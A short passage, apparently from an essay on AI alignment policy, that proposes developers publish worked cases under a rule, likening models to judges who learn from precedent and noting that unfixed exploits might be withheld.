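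Examples would make the rule clearer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026) compares AI models to judges, who learn what a principle means by seeing how earlier cases applied it. A developer could likewise publish its findings under the clause, with the facts, the baseline and the reason for choosing that baseline. Later models would also learn from these cases where the limits were, so the developer might have to leave out details of exploits it had not yet fixed.
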